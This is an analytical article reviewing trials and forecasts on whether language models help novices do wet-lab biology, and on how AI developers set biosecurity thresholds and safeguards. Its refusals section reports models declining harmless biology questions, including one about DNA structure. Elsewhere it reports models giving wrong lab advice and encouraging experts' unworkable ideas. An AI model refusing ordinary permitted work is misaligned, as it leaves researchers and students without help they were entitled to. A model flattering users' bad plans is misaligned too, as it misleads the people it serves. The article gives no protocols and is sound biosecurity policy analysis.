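Its most precise result comes from a written task. Non-experts wrote protocols for recreating a virus from its genetic material, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

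Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as AI making success "almost five times more likely", which is probably too high. Suppose 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%:

1.175 / (1 + 1.175) ≈ 0.54

People with AI would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would be only about 1.6. The Institute didn't publish the success rates, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

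Transformer also wrote that the Institute tested this ability in a real wet lab. The Institute had a laboratory try some AI-written protocols, but only to check its own scoring. The Institute doesn't say that the novices carried out any of the protocols they wrote.

The Institute's claim that novices with an LLM can succeed at hard bench tasks comes from separate internal studies. The Institute doesn't say how many people took part, how many succeeded, what the tasks were, or whether there was a control group. It may have good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but publishing the number of participants and their success rate seems unlikely to help an attacker.

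The Institute also reports that novices who interacted more with the model during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The model's advice may have helped them, but determined people probably ask more questions and also work more carefully, so they would do better even if the advice were useless. The Institute says it aims to release more results from this work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the only large trial with published results (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet.

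The participants were novices at bench work, but they were not typical members of the public. The study excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. They scored about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning on which the population average is 100.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and, after its release during the trial, GPT-5. The developers switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The internet group could read websites, papers and forums and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and the network. In an exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the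 conclusions.

Participants attempted five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used unrelated, low-risk materials in different tasks, so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

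The researchers told participants only what they had to achieve. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they weren't allowed to study between sessions or ask other people for help.

The results are more trustworthy because the team registered its main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, paid for part of the work and advised on the design. Its members would welcome a finding that AI didn't help, so it matters that Active Site registered its main outcome in advance.

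### What the two groups achieved

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. The table gives the results for each task. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio above 1 means the group with AI succeeded more often.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
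| Keeping cells alive (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row shows the main outcome, and the estimate is very imprecise. AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead.

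The trial had too few successes to measure this outcome well. Based on pilot simulations, Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a difference that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to roughly 12% of the AI group finishing. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make a huge difference, but it provides little evidence about whether they doubled a novice's odds of finishing.

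The Los Alamos task, by contrast, was easy enough that most of the control group eventually finished it, which left AI little room to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks are useful only if a good number of people can complete them with AI, and the Active Site trial shows how hard it is to choose one in advance.

Keeping cells alive gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with AI, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, and P was 0.025. Both P values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks and used a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped and so makes it easier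 to find a benefit. But people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that AI helped with this task.

### Was there a smaller benefit?

Because the main outcome depended on only nine people, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They used a statistical model in which AI's effects on the tasks were related and some participants were more skilled than others. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

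This is the most useful single number from the trial, but it has weaknesses. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. The estimate is also for one task at a time, and a project that requires several successes in a row could magnify a small benefit. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three:

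1.42³ ≈ 2.9

The trial showed no sign of such an increase. The model's estimate for completing the core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Active Site's shorter account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports 16 out of 17. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A few extra people who got started would therefore put the AI group ahead at step after step, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be with independent steps, where it would be almost impossible if AI made no difference. A separate analysis of how far each person got put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI probably helped people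 get started and get further, though often not as far as a finished result.

Differences between people seem to have mattered at least as much as AI. Only people who had succeeded with the cells could attempt to produce a virus, so completing the core meant succeeding at both the virus and the DNA tasks. Four people in one group and five in the other did so, compared with about two per group if success at those two tasks had been unrelated. This suggests that a few capable people accounted for much of the success. On the cell task, scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success, while having AI was associated with about 1.8 times the odds. Earlier biology experience made no clear difference, perhaps because nobody had much of it.

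### How wrong were the forecasters?

Before the results came out, biology specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted what share of participants would complete the core tasks. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, according to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group.

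The forecast was further off for the AI group than for the internet group. If each person in the internet group had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed about 9% of the time, so that forecast was high but reasonable. If each person in the AI group had a 27% chance, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded, and four or fewer would succeed less than once in a million trials. The trial was too small to measure AI's effect precisely, but it was easily large enough to show that the forecast for the AI group was wrong.

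The forecasters may have been roughly right about how much AI helps in relative terms but badly underestimated how difficult the work was. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial's interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

In Active Site's trial, AI helped most with keeping cells alive, and the AI group did slightly worse than the control group at joining DNA. Active Site had expected AI to help more with joining DNA. In its pilot simulations, AI raised success at that task by 27 points, from 58.5% to 85.5%, and success at keeping cells alive by only five. Joining DNA involves a lot of reading and planning, which seemed ideal for an LLM, while caring for cells seemed to depend on practice.

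### Bad advice in the DNA task

When the trial's results came out in February 2026, many readers concluded that the novices had failed because AI can't teach hand skills. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, compared the trial with Zhang's computer-based one, in which AI helped novices a great deal. It concluded that the mental barriers to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones.

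Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested that explanation with the trial's records. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, focused on the DNA task. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. They could do all of this on a computer, so an LLM should have been able to help.

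In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as though about four in five of the 56 had failed at the bench.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez's team read the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces they had used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but a method that couldn't work, which left only 29 people with a plan that could have succeeded.

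| | Original count | After checking the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI who had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't succeed, 31 (almost two-thirds) had a plan that couldn't work, so better hand skills couldn't have made the difference. Rodriguez and colleagues also analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice.

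Better advice might have given the AI group a clear lead instead of a small deficit. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The AI group's success rate would then have been 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group.

That estimate is probably too optimistic. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench, and those who chose badly might have failed anyway. For this reason, Rodriguez's team describes 41% as an upper limit on the success rate. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether people without AI made the same mistakes less often.

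Still, the reanalysis changes how we should interpret the trial. If hand skill had been the only obstacle, a more knowledgeable model would hardly have helped. But developers can fix bad advice by training better models, and they may already have fixed some of it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and that newer models handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

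In their comparison of old and new models, though, no novice returned to the laboratory to try the better advice. Somebody who gets the right answer can still misread it, doubt it or spoil the sample. Even in the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

### Why didn't AI help more?

Those 17 are the best evidence that hand skills were an obstacle. Participants also made it fairly clear that text wasn't always what they needed, as both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how fast to move and what a healthy sample looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

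People did best on the tasks that seem to rely most on hand skills, so those skills can't be the whole explanation. Without a teacher, about four in five learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half kept their cells alive. AI users needed fewer attempts on both tasks. The participants got usable step-by-step instructions for the cell task, but the models often got the details of the DNA task wrong.

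Some of the wrong advice may have resulted from participants giving the LLM too little information. An LLM can't choose between pieces of DNA without information about them, and a beginner may not know what to supply. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

Using AI more didn't clearly lead to more success. On the cell task, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with both no benefit and the pattern the UK Institute reported. If both results are right, the quality of users' questions probably matters more than the number, and a newer model that gives good answers to bad questions would reduce the problem without extra training.

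Participants also had little time, especially for virus production. The median time to succeed at the cell task was 45 days in the internet group, which left less than two weeks to produce a virus, and 31 days in the AI group, which left more than three weeks. Among people who succeeded at the cell task, success rates on the virus task were fairly close, at 26% with AI and 21% without. Much of the AI group's lead on the virus task therefore came from more people reaching it. In a longer trial, more people in both groups would probably have finished, and the slower internet group might have caught up.

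Bad advice is the best-supported explanation for the poor results on the DNA task, because the notebooks record what people used. Beginners' clumsiness and the deadline probably account for more of the failures on the virus task, but nobody has published a similar check of those records. Weak prompting is the hardest to separate from the other causes, because better questions might have prevented many of the wrong answers.

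A patient person with bad intentions could take a year instead of eight weeks, study in the evenings, and get much better at using AI. But Active Site had already supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it had simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case or as evidence that participants could complete a whole project alone.

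### The missing trial

No published laboratory trial has tested novices with models from 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work in November, when the models in the Active Site trial were more than a year old. No published trial has tested whether AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory, either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that how much AI helps may depend on how much people already know, and that experts could use it to work in neighbouring fields. Someone with a few years of experience would be better able to notice the mistakes that misled the novices.

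The gap exists partly because these trials are slow. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site study, writes in his account for METR that the study took four people more than a year, and that developers released four leading models while the participants were still working. The study cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. He considers that affordable, since the LAB-Bench question set cost an estimated $2.9 million to build, and says the main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such studies. He would like to see a trial every six months, and would like companies to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

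Active Site says it is committed to repeating the work, and a second trial should be easier to plan because the researchers now know how novices perform without AI. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter. If 2026 models raised completion of the core tasks by that much, from 6.6% to about 22%, another trial of the same size would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting the gain. If they only doubled the rate, the trial would probably fail again to detect a difference.

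## What would follow if AI let non-specialists do laboratory work?

If a future trial found that AI lets most novices complete a laboratory task that few of them could manage with only the internet, that wouldn't show that the novices had become experts. Someone who completes a task with help at every stage may be unable to repeat it alone, or to adapt it when a machine breaks. To find out, researchers would have to ask the novices to repeat the task without AI. The trial also wouldn't show that the AI system can do research, because the organisers would have picked a task they already knew how to do.

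Laboratory work is also only one part of any project. A new vaccine needs clinical trials, a factory and a regulator's approval. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as a chain that runs from intention through laboratory work to release. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, no public experiment had shown by May 2026 whether AI can help people make real pathogens, and no study had looked at large-scale production.

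### Small gains over several steps

A modest gain at each step can still make a big difference to a whole project. Imagine a project with five steps, each of which a novice has a 50% chance of completing. If the steps are independent, her chance of finishing is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

If AI raises her chance at each step to 70%, it becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

AI made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but it made the whole project 5.4 times as likely to succeed. In absolute terms, the project's chance of success rose by 14 percentage points. A university considering an AI tutor for its students should care about the absolute gain, since it means that 14 more students in every 100 will finish. A relative gain is not very informative without the starting point, because five times one in a million is still only five in a million.

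Real steps aren't independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them. In the extreme case, half of novices can do every step and the other half can't do any. AI then raises the overall success rate from 50% to 70%, which makes success only 1.4 times as likely, although the absolute gain is larger than before.

People can also try again, and it matters a great deal when they find out that they have failed.

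| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one attempt | 3% | 17% | 5.4 | 14 points |
| The same people succeed at every step | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 20 points |
| Independent steps, three attempts at the whole project | 9% | 42% | 4.7 | 33 points |
| Independent steps, up to three attempts at each step | 51% | 87% | 1.7 | 36 points |

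In the third row, the novice discovers a failure only at the end and has to start again, while in the fourth she notices it at once and repeats the step. An AI system that only told her when a step had failed, without improving her skill, would therefore raise her chances from 9% to 51%, which is more than she would gain from the better skill alone.

### Who would benefit?

The most obvious benefit is in training. Beginners in the Active Site trial had no teacher, and those with AI learned to keep cells alive sooner than those without it, which suggests that AI can do some of a supervisor's work.

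Small laboratories that can't afford to hire a specialist could get specialist advice from AI. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research a technique for preparing patient samples. Little has been published on the technique, and Quick, who knows the subject well, graded the reports. The best two reports scored 85%, and both came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of these reports cost five cents and took three and a half minutes to produce. The test had only one question and one grader. The models' facts were nearly always right, but most of the reports repeated doubtful claims from the literature, which a laboratory without a specialist might not notice.

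Researchers who move into a new field could benefit most, because they already know how to judge evidence. Much of the support for this comes from computer work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions Biomni, which uses Claude to speed up the analysis of biological data. In November 2026, Hindustan Times described a project in which about 2,000 OpenAI agents analysed data from about eight million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Sarah Teichmann, a founder of the Human Cell Atlas, said that AI could help more researchers explore such collections. Researchers will still need laboratory work to find out whether any of the clues are right.

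### The misuse concern

According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), the risk from biological weapons depends on how many people have the skills to make one, how many of them want to, and how much harm they could do. Only a few hundred virologists have trained in the top programmes. If chatbots give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the article argues, the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude.

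The weak point is "the same skills", which the article infers from models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. A few months later, participants in the Active Site trial had access to the best of those models, and most still failed at the laboratory work.

Righetti (2025) quantifies the argument in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers attackers who act alone or in very small groups, and estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of those would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He then supposes that AI becomes good at coaching people through both laboratory work and planning.

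| Group | People in the group | Could make a virus now | Could with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

By these figures, the number of people who could make a virus would rise about tenfold, from 430,000 to 4.3 million. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15% to 1%, partly because he thinks the newly capable people are much less likely to try than the biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave slightly lower figures, typically a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

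The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Its 90% range for the chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the true figure might not exceed today's central estimate. No trial has yet found a gain for graduates close to the ten points the model assumes. But a sevenfold rise in the risk of an epidemic would be very serious, though far smaller than "orders of magnitude".

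### How developers set their thresholds

AI companies had to decide how much help to a novice was too much before anyone had finished a large laboratory trial. OpenAI defined its "High" level in biology as the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It first applied the label in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same label, with the same caveat, a month later. An OpenAI staff member told Fortune (2025) that releasing the agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure they were necessary.

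Anthropic had done something similar in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic hadn't shown to be well below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company hadn't yet determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

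Opus 4's results in written planning trials were a large part of what had changed. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan, and those with Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic had much less evidence from the laboratory. In a 2024 pilot, eight people attempted basic tasks, and those with Claude did no better than the others. Everyone did surprisingly well, though, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many people thought. It is more likely that they did well because the tasks were easy, since more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the harder tasks in the Active Site trial.

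"We cannot rule it out" became the standard partly because nobody can run an experiment to prove the danger. Hindustan Times points out that asking novices to make parts of a real weapon would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for proof before building them will have a dangerous model on sale for those months.

The size of the possible harm matters even more. Suppose a company thinks there's a 10% chance that its new model is the kind of coach in Righetti's scenario. By his figures, such a model would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, so releasing the new model without safeguards would cause 1,200 in expectation. Few people would demand 95% certainty before acting on a risk that large. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's early classification for this kind of caution.

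The drawback is that a company can almost never show that the safeguards have become unnecessary. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might relax them if it concluded Opus 4 was below the threshold. But even the Active Site trial couldn't rule out that AI had doubled novices' success. A company that has to rule out uplift will need a much larger trial or an easier test.

Under Anthropic's later thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its specific advice could save even experts a lot of time. That is an odd reason, since CB-1 is about people who aren't experts. It makes sense only if advice that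 helps a specialist also helps a beginner, and the laboratory trials give little support for that.

Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which it revises every few months, and calls the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording covered models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new wording, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

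Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but hadn't crossed CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the old wording. According to a commentary on gentic.news, gaps in measurement also make companies more likely to conclude that a threshold hasn't been crossed, because a company that can't test for an ability won't find it. The conclusion made less difference here than it might have, since Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of danger.

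### Novices or trained people?

These thresholds mostly concern people with little training, and critics have disputed that focus for opposite reasons. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues doubted that LLMs were giving anyone meaningful help. They found only four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The study with the most alarming conclusion did not compare chatbots with the internet, and none of the other three reported a statistically significant effect. They also stressed that getting information is an early step, after which an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. By some estimates, only about 30,000 people in the world have both the skills and the materials. They concluded that AI was a future biological risk rather than an immediate one, and called for studies of every step an attack requires.

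The first part of this case now looks weak, because models released in 2025 helped people much more than the internet did in several written trials, including Anthropic's and the one by Zhang's team. The Active Site trial supports the second part, which still looks sound.

But the argument about the chain is also a reason to worry about trained people. Someone who works in a biology laboratory already has the equipment, a plausible reason to order materials and years of practice. If such a person lacks only some specialist knowledge, a model may be able to supply it. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

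Trained people are also better able to spot a model's bad advice. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, says in Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology may be more likely to benefit from AI. Training doesn't fully protect them, though. Anthropic's evaluators found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged them and elaborated on it.

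The best argument for watching novices is that there are many of them. If AI could coach people through laboratory work, well over half of the total risk would come from science and engineering graduates, according to Righetti's middle estimates. Biologists with doctorates would remain the most capable group, but there are only 150,000 of them, compared with 20 million graduates. Almost nobody has ever wanted to cause an epidemic, so this result depends heavily on guesses about how many people in each group would want to.

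AI will probably be useful to trained people for some time before it can guide a complete beginner through months of laboratory work, so a company that measures only how much it helps beginners will get a late warning. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial, says that the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or people who are very good at using AI.

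Companies therefore have good reason to test both groups. "Novice" is too broad a category for these tests. The people who matter most in Righetti's scenario have a science degree but little specialist training. That will soon describe many of the undergraduates in the Active Site trial, but not a film student in Zhang's trial.

### What forecasters expect

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the specialists' median estimate of the chance of one in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would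 be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that score until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The participants' answers therefore seemed to imply that the risk had already risen fivefold.

There are reasons to doubt this. The specialists gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That is lower than their figure for AI scoring well on a 322-question test, although the influenza scenario sounds far more dangerous. Perhaps they took a high score as a sign of much wider abilities, including the ability to help experts. They may also have found it hard to think consistently about such small probabilities.

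A second survey by the Institute allows a rough check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned the 77 people who forecast the Active Site trial's results. By then o3 had already achieved its high score, but the median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey defined such an outbreak more broadly, to include economic damage. The comparison isn't exact because the panels were different, but it suggests that forecasters found the test score more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model had achieved it.

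Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The virologists' forecasts had been the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

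Parry and colleagues also asked about a more worrying result, in which a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast for an outbreak would then rise to 0.7%. The respondents therefore thought that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, which makes sense if laboratory work is only one of several obstacles.

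In the scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza, the specialists in the first survey thought that two measures together would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing almost 90% of the increase. The first is for AI companies to keep their most capable models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their safeguards. The second is a law requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders.

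### The cost of refusals

Safeguards will block some harmless questions even if the danger turns out to be real, because almost everyone who asks a biology question means no harm. Suppose that ten out of every million biology questions come from somebody planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of those ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless questions. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a very rare danger has this problem.

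When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. When they flagged a biology question, the system switched to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut these switches by about 85%. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means or how to revise for a biology course. In the example above, the same reduction in false alarms would leave 1,500 blocked questions instead of 10,000. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the filter still catches.

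Working biologists have complained as well. Constantinides and Quick report that Claude Opus once refused to discuss the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. When they ran their comparison in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer their question about patient samples, but every open-weight model they tried answered it.

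Their experience shows a weakness in the safeguards the forecasters favoured. Closed models with strong filters reduce the risk only if attackers can't get equally good help elsewhere, and open-weight models now perform nearly as well as closed ones on at least some specialist questions. A refusal may then delay an honest researcher by an afternoon but barely hinder an attacker. Filters on the best models still delay attackers as long as open-weight models are some months behind on the most dangerous tasks, but nobody has published a trial that compares novices using the two kinds of model.

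Checks on DNA orders don't have this weakness, because they work the same way whichever model the customer used. The heads of several leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to make such checks universal. Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that Congress hadn't yet passed a law to do this.

Another way to reduce the burden is to treat known researchers differently from strangers. AI Frontiers proposed this in 2025, with filters for ordinary accounts and a vetting process for scientists who need more access. In September 2026, Anthropic began to give vetted life scientists wider access through a programme it developed with the US government. But vetting suits researchers at large universities better than students or small laboratories in poor countries, who have the most to gain from an AI adviser. It also offers little protection against a trained person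 with a good job who intends to cause harm.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Governments can also prepare for outbreaks, which helps whether or not AI contributed to them. In October 2026, the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the first organisation in the world dedicated to the subject. According to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. It will start by working on earlier detection of new biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

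OpenAI has promised a further £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million. These contributions consist of computing power, credits for using the companies' models, special access and technical support, so the lab can't spend them on scientists or equipment. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part.

The lab's first tasks don't include measuring uplift, which remains the work of bodies such as the AI Security Institute. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid) reports that the government announced another 120 million for the Institute at the same time, and 65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. (The article gives these sums in euros, but its dollar conversion and the government's own text suggest the amounts are in pounds.) The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so the Institute's extra money would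 pay for more than 80 trials of that size.
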